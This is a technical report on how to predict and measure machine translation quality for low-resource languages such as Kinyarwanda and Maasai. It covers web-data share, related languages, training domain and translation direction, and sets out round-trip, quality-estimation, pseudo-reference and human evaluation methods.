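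Examples are most useful when they resemble the text the system will translate. Siddhant and colleagues tested this on Lithuanian news by changing the source of the parallel data in other languages. The two translation directions scored 18.4 and 8.6 when that data was news, and 7.9 and 4.1 when it was the Bible, the main parallel text for many small languages.

Carraro and colleagues found an even larger effect within one language. Their first models learned from written Nheengatu, including a translation of the Brazilian constitution, and scored 23.1 chrF++ on transcribed conversation. They then added 3,408 sentence pairs, 1,156 of them speech, and the conversation score rose to 46.8. Scores on written text changed by less than one point. The new data also included dictionary examples and school books, so the speech pairs may not account for the whole gain.

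The same holds for help given during translation. When Carraro and colleagues marked legal terms in the source with their Nheengatu equivalents, the share of terms translated correctly rose from 47.8% to 57.3%. The same kind of hint lowered scores on conversation by about one point, because people seldom use the dictionary form of a word in speech.

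## What predicts low-resource quality better: data, related languages and direction

Someone who can't test a system in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, can find out how much text the language has online and which larger languages resemble it. They may also learn what kind of text the developers trained on, and they know whether they need to translate into or out of Kinyarwanda. Together, these facts are a better guide to the system's likely quality than its German score, but each has large exceptions.

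### How much text the language has

The best recent measurement comes from *M-GATE*, which tests 53 models, many of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 82 configurations. Each model translates 100 English sentences into a language and then, in a separate request, translates its own output back into English. Three small language models from different companies compare the result with the original and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. *M-GATE* converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and reports results for the 50 hardest sentences. Many of these depend on irony, an allusion or working out which of two people did something, so plain text would probably score higher.

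The benchmark measures the amount of text in each language by the language's share of Common Crawl. German has 5.98% of the pages and Fijian has 0.0001%, a ratio of about 60,000. On an ordinary scale, nearly all the low-resource languages would fall just above zero, so the developers use the base-10 logarithm of the percentage, which is about 0.8 for German and −4 for Fijian. On this scale, a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as much as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. That makes sense because ten thousand more sentences help a model a lot when it has seen only twenty thousand, and hardly at all when it has seen a billion.

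Over the 29 languages, the correlation between this logarithm and the average translation score is 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.94. The correlation is also 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the other 19, which suggests that the result does not arise only because European languages tend to have more text and resemble English.

Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74, so the amount of text accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages. A straight line through the averages rises by roughly 0.11 for every tenfold increase in share. Languages typically miss the line by about 0.1, and about one in twenty would miss it by more than 0.2. An error of 0.2 is nearly a full point on the judges' five-point scale, about the difference between losing a substantive part of the meaning and losing a nuance. These are some of the languages, with the average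 over all configurations and the score that the line gives:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Average score | Score from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Assamese | 0.004% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
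| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Maltese and Kinyarwanda have the same share of the web, but Maltese scores 0.31 higher. *M-GATE* attributes this to Maltese being an official language of the European Union, which pays for a steady supply of professional translations that a count of web pages misses. Indonesian is an exception in the other direction, scoring 0.18 lower than Icelandic despite having about 29 times its share. One possible reason is that Indonesian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so translating into Indonesian can lose the distinction and translating back can produce the wrong pronoun. Finnish, which has the same feature, also falls below the line. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, part of Indonesian's low score comes from the method rather than from poor Indonesian.

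The number of speakers is a worse guide to translation quality than the amount of text. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and Icelandic 370,000, but the web in the Philippines is mostly in English, and Tagalog has the smaller share of Common Crawl. That share is also an imperfect measure, because language-identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The benchmark includes only languages with a settled spelling and a recognised authority on usage, so it excluded Kurdish, which has two standards and two alphabets. Languages whose speakers disagree about spelling may well do worse than the line predicts.

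The line also averages over old and new models. From the oldest to the newest models in *M-GATE* (May 2024 to June 2026), the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten lowest-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine highest-resource ones. The line therefore probably underestimates a recent model's score in a low-resource language.

Meta's team used another measure of data, the number of parallel documents, and found a similar picture. Alastruey and colleagues plotted the quality of one of their models on the Bible in 1,560 languages against these counts. They saw shifts in quality at about 1 million and 40,000 documents, and used those points to define their resource levels. A few languages with more than a million documents still had poor translations, though exceptions were rarer at the top of the scale than at the bottom. After looking at those cases, the team suspected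 very bad data, data from a single narrow subject, or a script that the tokenizer handled badly. A large document count is therefore weaker evidence of good translation when nobody has checked what the documents contain.

### Which languages it resembles

Some languages translate well despite having fewer than 1,000 parallel documents, and Meta's team suspected that this is because they resemble a high-resource language. An older experiment supports that explanation. mBART's pretraining data contained almost identical amounts of Afrikaans and Sinhala, 242 million and 243 million tokens. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 web sentence pairs for each language. It scored 33.9 BLEU from English into Afrikaans and 6.6 into Sinhala. Into English, it scored 44.8 from Afrikaans and 13.8 from Sinhala.

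Afrikaans is a Germanic language that shares an alphabet and many words with English, while Sinhala has its own script and a very different vocabulary. BLEU exaggerates the gap because it counts a Sinhala word with one wrong ending as a complete mismatch, and the test sentences also differed, but these problems are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Across the languages in that study, the amount of pre-training text explained only 31% of the variation in BLEU, compared with 74% for the newer benchmark's scores. The study had only ten languages, so the 31% is uncertain.

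Related languages usually share both vocabulary and grammar, which makes it hard to tell which of them helps. Louchheim, Sotnichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Using Encipherment to Isolate Conditions for the Successful Fine-tuning*, separated the two by inventing languages. They took a real language and consistently replaced each word fragment in NLLB-200's vocabulary with another. This keeps the original grammar but produces words the model has never seen.

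In one experiment, researchers enciphered two sets of Spanish sentences from the European Parliament with different ciphers, producing two languages with identical grammar and no words in common. A version of NLLB-200 fine-tuned on both languages scored less than 1 chrF point better than versions fine-tuned on each alone. Czech gave the same result. Wayuunaiki, which about 420,000 people speak in Colombia and Venezuela, gained only slightly more, perhaps because NLLB-200 had never trained on any language of its family.

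They then applied a single cipher to both Spanish and Portuguese, so that any fragment the two languages shared before was still shared afterwards. Fine-tuning on the pair together now often gained more than 5 chrF points. Czech with Slovak gained too, and German with Dutch gained less. To measure how far the vocabularies overlap, Louchheim and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

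P(t) is the share of fragment *t* in text from one language, Q(t) is its share in text from the other, and the sum runs over all fragments. The divergence is 0 if both languages use every fragment equally often, and it grows when fragments that are common in one are rare in the other. It was about 1.96 for Czech and Slovak, 2.26 for Spanish and Portuguese, and 3.63 for German and Dutch. Across all pairs of non-English Latin-script languages in the parliamentary data, a two-way version of the divergence had a correlation of −0.47 with the gain from joint training.

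That correlation leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, and it comes from a single run per pair. The study also measures how much a helper language adds during fine-tuning, not how good the final translations are. It has no test of shared vocabulary without shared grammar, because Spanish and Portuguese share both. The experiments show that similar grammar alone adds very little to a model that already covers 200 languages, but grammar may still affect how hard a language is.

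*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) fits a regression to NLLB-200's chrF++ scores in 364 directions, from seven source languages into 52 target languages. After allowing for the amount of data and whether the two languages share a script, scores were lower when the languages were more distantly related. They were also lower when the target language tends to put the main word of a phrase last, as Japanese and Turkish do by placing the verb after its object. Both studies can be right, since a language may be harder because its word order differs from that of English, even if adding a second language with the same word order doesn't help.

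Language family alone is a crude guide to translation quality. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025), which tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, reports average meaning-similarity scores of 0.93 for Romance and Germanic languages, 0.90 for Slavic, 0.89 for Austronesian (which includes Indonesian and Tagalog) and 0.84 for Sino-Tibetan (which includes Chinese). Chinese has far more text online than any Austronesian language, so the order doesn't follow the amount of data. But the averages of most of these families differ by less than the standard deviation within each family, which is between 0.09 and 0.13.

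Hindi is the most helpful kind of relative for Bhojpuri because the two share a script and much of their vocabulary. Human raters at WMT25 scored the best Bhojpuri translations close to 95 out of 100. Maasai has no well-supported relative, and its closest ones, such as Samburu, have hardly any text themselves.

A closely related language makes good translation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored only 1.7 in Bhojpuri, perhaps because it wrote Hindi instead. A tester can estimate vocabulary overlap with little compute by running a system's tokenizer over a few thousand sentences of each language and comparing the token counts. If the overlap is high, the tester should expect better quality but check more carefully that the output is in the right language.

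### What kind of text the system learned from

Even when a language has enough data and a helpful relative, its translations may be poor because the training text covers the wrong subjects. In *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024) used regression models to test three possible predictors of quality after fine-tuning: the size of the fine-tuning corpus, the similarity between the source and target languages, and domain similarity, which is the similarity between the fine-tuning text and the test text. Domain similarity mattered most.

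*EnSiTa* (2026) presents a collection of translations among English, Sinhala and Tamil in eight subject areas. It compares training and test text using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. For a model trained from scratch, the correlation between this divergence and the score on other subjects was −0.56. The correlation was weaker for pre-trained models, which had already seen other kinds of text.

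Pre-training did not protect those models completely. As *EnSiTa* fine-tuned NLLB on more text from one unusual subject area, the model's scores in the others fell steadily. The areas whose text differed most from the rest lowered scores the most, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across the eight areas. NLLB averaged 50.4 chrF++ on the other subjects after fine-tuning on only 1,000 pairs of health sentences, but 40.0 after fine-tuning on the Bible. The Bible or literature was the worst source for every model tested. A model trained from scratch gained from any extra parallel data, because it had no general ability to lose.

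This is a problem for small languages, whose parallel data is often mostly scripture. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) tested models trained on only 36,000 religious sentences for Guinea-Bissau Creole, also called Kiriol. On 1,000 general sentences from a dictionary, the models averaged 4.23 BLEU across translation to and from Portuguese and English, which is close to useless. Under Meta's levels, which are based on document counts, a language with that much data would be near the top of the extremely low-resource level.

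Vocabulary differs even within the Bible. Translators usually start with the New Testament, and developers then hope to use that translation to translate the Old Testament, which makes up three quarters of the Bible. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026) reports that, in an English version, 8.1% of the words in a held-out part of the New Testament did not occur in the training portion, compared with 25.9% of the words in the Old Testament.

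Results from high-resource languages tend to understate how much quality drops outside the training domain. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned mBART on 100,000 sentence pairs from Jehovah's Witness publications. Translating from English into Xhosa, a South African language, the model scored 34.9 BLEU on the same kind of text and 7.4 on the general sentences of FLORES. For French, with 100,000 pairs from summaries of European law, the scores were 34.6 and 18.8. The in-domain scores were almost equal, but on general text the Xhosa score fell by nearly four fifths and the French score by less than half. mBART had seen about 750 times as much French as Xhosa in pre-training, so it had much more knowledge of French to draw on. The subject areas also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

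Developers often don't disclose what their low-resource data contains, so this predictor is the hardest to look up. If the data is mostly scripture, a user should expect much worse results on a medical leaflet than the developer's test scores suggest.

### Into the language or out of it

The direction of translation is easy to know and makes a great difference. Alastruey and colleagues compared the two directions over as many languages as possible by translating the Gospel of John from English into 1,560 languages, and from those languages into English. They then sorted the languages from best to worst.

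In translation into the other languages, the scores of every system from outside the project fell to nearly the level of random output after 300 to 400 languages, while the project's own OMT systems stayed above that level for about 1,200. Scores for translation into English did not collapse in this way, and the project's models could convey the basic meaning from roughly twice as many languages as NLLB-200 could. One of them, OMT-NLLB, can translate from almost any of the languages but into only about 250.

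The test's weaknesses don't all favour the same systems. Every model had probably seen the English Gospel in training, which makes translation into English look better than it is. The team gave the outside systems simple prompts and no example translations, so better prompting might extend their range somewhat. No automatic metric can judge whether a sentence in a very small language is grammatical, so a score above random doesn't mean a speaker would accept the translation. The 1,200 figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of languages the OMT models write usefully.

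Human ratings show the same pattern. Raters compared OMT-LLaMA with the outside system that had done best in automatic tests, covering 57 translation directions on a scale where 5 is perfect. In this comparison, "larger" languages have at least 1 million parallel documents and "smaller" ones have fewer.

| Direction | Best outside system | OMT-LLaMA | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger to larger | 3.45 | 4.03 | 16 |
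| Smaller to larger | 2.69 | 3.26 | 15 |
| Smaller to smaller | 2.66 | 2.96 | 8 |
| Larger to smaller | 1.61 | 2.99 | 18 |

The outside systems were more than a point worse at translating from a larger language into a smaller one than at the reverse. For OMT-LLaMA, which Meta trained specifically to write small languages, the difference was 0.27. Direction therefore predicts quality strongly for a general-purpose system and less strongly for a system whose developers have worked on the problem. The languages differ from row to row, and eight directions are too few to draw conclusions about translation between two small languages.

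### When the other language isn't English

Most tests pair each language with English, but many people need other pairs, such as Spanish to K'iche' in Guatemala. Alastruey and colleagues paired each language in BOUQuET with at least one larger neighbour, usually the main language of the same country. For example, they paired Basque, Catalan and many indigenous languages of the Americas with Spanish. This gave 514 translation directions without English. The scores below, where higher is better, come from BLASER 3, the team's own metric, with a penalty for output in the wrong language.

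| System | Into English | Into the neighbour | From English | From the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Translating into a smaller language from a neighbouring language instead of English changes the score by at most 0.01. Translating from the smaller language into the neighbour instead of English lowers it by 0.05 to 0.08. Translating into the smaller language is hardest, whether from English or the neighbour. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the target language, so a Kenyan clinic can expect about the same quality of Maasai from a Swahili original as from an English one.

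Some translations into a neighbouring language, however, scored better than translations into English, including Amis (from Taiwan) into Chinese, Aguaruna (from Peru) into Spanish and Baatonum (from Benin) into French. More training data for those pairs could explain this, but the metric may also give higher scores for the same quality in languages other than English.

Other evidence suggests that the source language matters more. OMT-LLaMA 8B's chrF++ score was 32.8 from English and 30.0 from the neighbours, a small drop that doesn't appear in the BLASER 3 scores. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, every source other than English lowered NLLB-200's scores, and Arabic lowered them by 3.65 chrF++ points. That study used the same seven sources for every target, whereas Meta chose partners that people translate from and that probably have more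 parallel data with the smaller language. A local partner may therefore do about as well as English, but an arbitrary source will usually do somewhat worse.

Direction also affects whether an improvement carries over. Meta's team fine-tuned OMT-LLaMA on 25 difficult languages in both directions. For the 20 hardest, the average chrF++ score from English rose from 24.1 to 28.9, while the score into English fell from 29.9 to 29.0. For the other five, the score into English fell much further, from 48.4 to 42.7. The team suspects that the model trained too often on the same English sentences, a problem the NiuTrans.LMT developers also found in their own fine-tuning data. Adding similar translated sentences to the prompt helped more with translation into English, raising scores for the 20 hardest languages by 6.3 points into English and 2.7 points from English.

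### A forecast for Kinyarwanda

Suppose a health service in Rwanda is considering a general-purpose language model for leaflets in Kinyarwanda, and nobody has published a translation score for the language.

- **Data.** Kinyarwanda has 0.003% of Common Crawl. Fitting the line without Kinyarwanda still gives about 0.53 for an average model, and the range that would cover about 19 languages in 20 runs from 0.32 to 0.74.
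- **Relatives.** Kirundi, from neighbouring Burundi, is so close that speakers of the two languages understand each other, but it has little text too. Swahili has much more text and shares far less vocabulary. Kinyarwanda therefore lacks the advantage that Bhojpuri gets from Hindi, or that Assamese probably gets from Bengali, and the forecast belongs in the lower half of the range.
- **Domain.** The developers are unlikely to disclose what their Kinyarwanda data contains. Leaflets use simpler sentences than the benchmark's hardest ones, which should help, but they also contain medical terms that scripture and news don't cover. The two effects could cancel or not, so this adds uncertainty without moving the estimate.
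- **Direction.** The leaflets have to go into Kinyarwanda, which is the harder way. A score that combines both directions will probably be too favourable.

A reasonable forecast is a score of about 0.45 on the benchmark's hard sentences, though anything from 0.3 to 0.6 would be unsurprising. At 0.45, a typical hard sentence loses a substantial part of its meaning, so a careful health service would check the translations before sending them out.

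The actual average in *M-GATE* is 0.43. The forecast was close, but lowering it because the language had no helpful relative was a matter of judgement. The same reasoning would have failed for Maltese, which has a similar share of the web and no close relative among the best-supported European languages.

The average is also a poor predictor of any particular model's score. Scores in Kinyarwanda run from 0.01 for Mistral Small 3.2 to 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a much wider range than forecast. German scores hardly distinguish the models. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scores 0.91 in German and Mistral Medium 3.1 scores 0.88, but in Kinyarwanda they score 0.57 and 0.05. Results in other languages with little text would have shown this gap. In Tigrinya, Quechua, Guarani, Fijian and Dzongkha, GPT-5.4 scores between 0.36 and 0.65, while Mistral Medium 3.1 scores at most 0.03.

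## Estimating quality in a language without reference translations

A forecast for a language is a poor guide to how any one model will perform, so a health service has to test the model it wants to use. In most languages, it won't find reference translations of text similar to its leaflets. It can still estimate quality in several ways, which range from a few hours of computing to a working day or more for two fluent speakers.

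### Translating out and back

*M-GATE* scores models by having them translate English text into another language and back, and a tester can do the same with any system. A judge, usually a language model, compares the two English texts, so it doesn't need to know the other language, such as Maasai. The tester can use any English text, including a leaflet written last week that no model can have seen in training.

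*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark called Lost in Translation. The benchmark starts from 200 English passages, including academic abstracts, slang and sentences whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. Each passage is translated through four other languages in turn and then back into English, and eight such sequences give 1,600 samples. The African sequence runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, lists the errors in the returned text. A minor error deducts 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, so a passage with many serious errors can score below zero. The usual pass mark is 80.

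These are the average scores of some of the models. The first column covers three sequences through languages such as Japanese, German and Turkish.

| Model | High-resource sequences | African sequence | South American sequence | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, with reasoning | 88.9 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 88.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 26.5 |
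| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 88.1 | 72.6 | −6.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 87.6 | 74.8 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 87.1 | 18.4 | −24.7 | −3.2 |

Three open models scored above 88 on the high-resource sequences, within 3 points of Gemini 3 Flash. On the low-resource sequences, no open model scored above 43.7, and Gemini was more than 30 points ahead of all of them. Across the 22 configurations, rho between the high-resource and low-resource averages is 0.78, so the two rankings are fairly similar. The high-resource ranking is again least useful for comparing models with similar high-resource scores. For example, GLM-4.7 is 1 point behind Gemma 4 with reasoning on the high-resource sequences but 36 points behind it on the low-resource ones.

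The sequences make the test hard, but they also make its results harder to interpret. If each of a passage's five translations preserved 90% of the meaning and the losses multiplied, 59% would remain, compared with 81% after a simple round trip. The score also doesn't show which of the four languages caused the loss. Gemma 4's collapse in the South American sequence could come from Quechua, Guarani or both, and Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the design obscures performance in single languages. A clinic interested in one language should run a simple round trip through that language alone.

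### How a round trip hides a failure

A system can pass a round-trip test without translating into the target language. If it is asked to translate English into Guarani and back, and returns the English text unchanged both times, the judge finds a perfect match. Early statistical systems often passed round trips by copying. Skorobogat and colleagues consider newer systems free of this flaw, but Google's 2022 model for a thousand languages still sometimes copied its input. A system can also pass by writing in a neighbouring language. If it writes Swahili when asked for Maasai, it will probably preserve the meaning when it translates back into English, because it reads and writes Swahili well.

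Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model has swapped the Maasai words for "morning" and "evening". It translates "take one tablet in the morning" with the word for evening, then translates that word back as "morning". The English matches the original, but a patient who follows the Maasai takes the tablet at the wrong time. The same model translates in both directions, so it is likely to repeat its mistake. Models that learn a language without parallel data are prone to this kind of confusion. Ungrammatical Maasai can also go unnoticed if the model translates it back into correct English.

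Skorobogat and colleagues tested some of the classic objections to round-trip translation on 480 further samples with idioms, ambiguous words, shifts of tone and sentences that mislead the reader until the end. The models ranked almost as they had in the main benchmark (rho = 0.95). The team also read the outputs and found that stronger models tended to preserve awkward phrasing when translating back instead of repairing it. This is good evidence against the objection that translating back tidies up bad translations. But both sets of samples rely on round trips, so a failure that round trips hide would not show up in either.

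The main evidence that these scores reflect what users experience is their rank correlation (rho) of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The team tested three models, each with and without reasoning, on simple round trips through Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. With six items, a rho of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, and chance would produce agreement at least this close about once in 120 tries. The agreement is therefore probably real, though LMArena's users mostly rate chat answers, not translations. All seven languages are among the best supported in the world, so citing the 0.94 to defend a round trip through Guarani assumes that the test's validity also transfers to low-resource languages.

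Some weaknesses of round-trip testing are easy to reduce. Language identification on the intermediate text detects output in Swahili instead of Maasai, and a high chrF score between the English source and the supposed Maasai reveals copying. Using a different system to translate back makes it less likely that errors in the two directions cancel out. If that system is weak in Maasai, however, it will garble good translations as well as bad ones, so the tester should also run a human translation through it to measure how much quality that step loses. After these checks, a bad result is a good reason to reject a system, but a good result only justifies further testing.

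### Scoring the translation against its source

In quality estimation, an evaluator model receives the source text and the translation and produces a score. Unlike round-trip translation, this method examines the text that the reader will see, but the evaluator has to know the target language.

In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine evaluators on the professional translations in FLORES-200, in all 41,412 directions between its 204 language varieties. They put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Since professionals made the translations, a reliable evaluator should score nearly all of them close to 1.

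| Evaluator | How it works | Average score | Directions where it scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | trained on human ratings | 0.62 | 21.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | prompted language model | 0.62 | 29.0% |
| ReMedy | trained on human preferences | 0.55 | 39.5% |
| CometKiwi | trained on human ratings | 0.33 | 0.1% |
| xCOMET | trained on human ratings | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| Bicleaner | filter for noisy parallel data | 0.21 | 0.5% |

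No evaluator ranked first in every direction, and in nearly half of them the best two were less than 0.05 apart. Averaging all nine gave 0.46, lower than the best three alone, because the weak evaluators lowered the result.

Qwen3 4B averaged 0.85 when its documentation listed both languages, 0.65 when it listed only the target language, and 0.41 when it listed only the source. All nine evaluators scored higher when they covered only the target than when they covered only the source, which makes sense because the evaluator has to judge whether the translation is well written. Quality estimation is therefore weakest for translation into a poorly supported language, which is also where systems make the most mistakes. Even the best evaluator averaged below 0.5 on professional translations in 18.3% of the directions.

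Some of those low scores may be accurate, because FLORES references contain serious errors in some languages, such as Jinghpaw. When a score is low, the test can't show whether the evaluator or the reference is at fault.

A larger problem is that the test contains no deliberately bad translations. An evaluator that gave 1 to every input would come first in all 41,412 directions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using these scores to choose an evaluator for each direction, but acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee it will reject poor translations. The rule could easily select the most lenient evaluator instead of the most accurate one.

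A tester can check an evaluator using translations known to be good, such as leaflets that a health ministry has already published in the language. The tester pairs each source text with its own translation, the same translation with a sentence removed, the translation of a different leaflet, and a text in a neighbouring language. An evaluator that doesn't clearly score the intact, correct translation highest is useless for estimating quality in that language. Even an evaluator that passes may miss subtler errors, such as a wrong dose.

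Even in well-supported languages, the score for a single translation is unreliable. Kanojia and colleagues compared MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET with human ratings in seven language pairs from WMT25. When the metrics scored two translations of the same passage, their ranking matched the human preference only 56% to 58% of the time. A tester should compare averages over hundreds of passages and not use a score to approve an individual leaflet.

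### Machine translations in place of references

A pseudo-reference is a machine translation that a tester uses as if it were a human reference. The tester can then score systems with chrF, which works in any script and requires no knowledge of the language. Finding a good enough machine translation is difficult.

Ten of the 16 WMT26 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues worked on had no human reference translations. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under up to five prompting conditions, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET scored the candidates without a reference, and a selection program picked one. GPT-5.5 then edited the choice where it looked weak.

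The first version of the program chose 145 documents in the wrong language, mostly in pairs with less-supported targets. (Language identification flagged 154, but nine of these were correct Indonesian that the software took for Malay.) The evaluators had given fluent Russian higher scores than correct Kazakh. The team solved this with a penalty. For each candidate, the program calculates

F = (x − μ) / σ − λp

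where *x* is the MetricX score with its sign reversed so that higher is better, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the candidates for that document, and λ is 3. If the candidate seems to be in the wrong language, *p* is the software's confidence in that judgement, from 0 to 1. Otherwise *p* is 0.

One document was a short piece of film dialogue to be translated into Kazakh. MetricX counts errors, so lower is better, and it gave a Russian candidate 1.65 and a Kazakh candidate 2.58. The mean for the document was 8.42 and the standard deviation was 8.21. Before the penalty, the Russian text scored (8.42 − 1.65) / 8.21 = 0.82 and the Kazakh text scored 0.71, so the Russian text ranked higher. The software identified the Russian text as Russian with certainty, which lowered its score to 0.82 − 3 = −2.18, so the program chose the Kazakh text. All three evaluators gave the Russian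 candidate the best score, so weighting them differently would not have changed the ranking without the penalty.

With the penalty, the software flagged none of the chosen documents. Two alternatives did worse. Choosing the candidate most similar to other good ones still left 87 flagged documents, because several models had made the same switch and the similarity between their outputs raised their scores. Having GPT-5.5 edit every document left almost none in the wrong language, but it rewrote more than 98% of them when fewer than 5% had been in the wrong language. However, the penalty also lowers the scores of correct Indonesian that the software mistakes for Malay.

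To test whether the pseudo-references rank systems correctly, the team used chrF to score 30 systems on 1,363 passages against both the pseudo-references and human translations. They then compared each ranking with the one from human ratings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human translations, which means that about 91% of system pairs were in the same order as in the human ratings, ignoring ties.

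The passages came from the six language pairs that had human translations, whose target languages are German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. They did not include Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, where most of the wrong-language choices occurred. Tau was 0.63 over all 16 pairs and 38 systems, though this figure covers different passages and systems. The method therefore works well on pairs that already had human references, but there is weaker evidence that it works on the others.

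Pseudo-references also favour the systems that produced them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF score against the set, but people ranked it eighth. A tester can avoid this bias by excluding the systems under comparison when choosing pseudo-references.

The method also requires at least one model that can write the language. Kanojia and colleagues suspect that for some Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian documents none of the candidates was trustworthy, and for Maasai the same would probably be true of most documents. Their language identification software recognises 97 languages, so someone working on a language it doesn't cover would need a broader tool, such as GlotLID.

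### From a metric score to a human one

A clinic can't tell from a chrF or MetricX score whether readers will understand a translation. Alastruey and colleagues tried to determine this for 1,560 languages, most of which had no human ratings. Their method replaces human ratings with a prediction, but it still needs a reference translation, for which it uses the Bible.

They took translations into English that people had rated on a five-point scale and scored them with MetricX, this time using references. They then fitted a curve that gives the expected human score for each MetricX score, constrained so that a better MetricX score never predicts a worse human one. Next, they scored each system's English translations of the Gospel of John with MetricX and used the curve to convert the results to expected human scores. They counted a language as passable if its average reached 2.5, which roughly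 means that most sentences keep their core meaning, and as good if it reached 3.5.

| System | Passable | Good |
|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 440 | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB | 416 | about 130 |
| NLLB-200 | 221 | about 130 |

The new models' advantage is therefore in rough understanding, since all three translate about the same number of languages well.

Extending the results from the rated languages to the others assumes that a given MetricX score means the same thing in all of them. This is more plausible because the team evaluated only translation into English. Whatever the source language, MetricX compares English output with an English reference, so it doesn't need to process any of the 1,560 languages. The team chose MetricX over their own metric, BLASER 3, because BLASER 3 shares an encoder with OMT-NLLB and might have scored that model's translations too highly.

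The same curve would be much harder to defend for translation out of English. Kanojia and colleagues took the translation of each passage that people had rated highest in the WMT25 ratings and scored it with MetricX, without a reference. The Estonian translations had an average error score of 8.26 and a human score of 88.9 out of 100. The Icelandic ones had a better error score, 7.57, but a worse human score, 83.4. A curve on which human scores always fall as error scores rise cannot fit both. Stricter Icelandic raters may explain some of the difference, but a curve fitted to ratings from many languages would have the same problem.

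The change of text is a weakness even for translation into English. The human ratings are of BOUQuET's everyday texts, but the curve is used to predict ratings for scripture, which the models have probably seen in training. If a model gets a high MetricX score because it memorized a passage, the curve will still predict a high human score. The counts are therefore probably too high for everyday text. They may be inflated more for the OMT models than for NLLB-200, since much of the OMT models' training data for the smallest languages was biblical.

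A small error in the curve would noticeably change the absolute counts. OMT-LLaMA has about 310 languages between 2.5 and 3.5, or 31 for each tenth of a point if they are evenly spread. If the curve overestimated scores by 0.3 points, about 93 languages would drop out of its count, leaving some 350. NLLB-200 would lose about 27 of its 221. OMT-LLaMA would still have about 1.8 times as many languages as NLLB-200, as long as the error was the same for both systems.

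A direct test of the assumption is to leave out one rated language, fit the curve to the others and predict the missing language's human score. Repeating this for every rated language gives the typical error. If the errors are larger for languages with little data, predictions for unrated languages deserve less trust, because most of them have even less data.

### A small human test

People who read the language can judge the translations directly, but developers often don't ask them. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, reviewed 82 papers on translation models from a leading group of conferences in 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They blame a lack of raters and the effort of setting up evaluation software. They built a tool, also called Pearmut, in which five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to get a working example, compared with 19 to 25 minutes in four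 other tools. Ten bilingual raters using Pearmut took about two minutes per translation. Most of them worked in well-supported languages such as Czech and Spanish, so raters in a low-resource language may need longer.

The texts should come from the intended use. A clinic can take 100 passages from its own leaflets and letters, spread over as many documents as possible, because passages from the same leaflet repeat words and share mistakes. If patients will also write to the clinic in Maasai, the test needs a second set made from messages that Maasai speakers wrote themselves.

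The clinic first has to define an acceptable translation. It could count a translation as acceptable if a reader who saw only the translation would do what the original tells them to do. A yes-or-no judgment is easier to interpret than a score out of 100, though raters can also mark errors so that the clinic learns what went wrong.

Raters should first check whether each passage is in the right language, dialect and script. If they go straight to judging quality, they may give good Swahili a high score even when the target was another language. Language identification software may not be able to identify the dialect.

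As in the test of a metric, two people should rate every passage independently and blind. Compare their agreement with what would be expected by chance. If each rater accepts 70% of the passages at random, they will agree on about 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so 60% agreement is barely better than chance, while 85% is reasonably good. The raters can then discuss the passages they disagree on.

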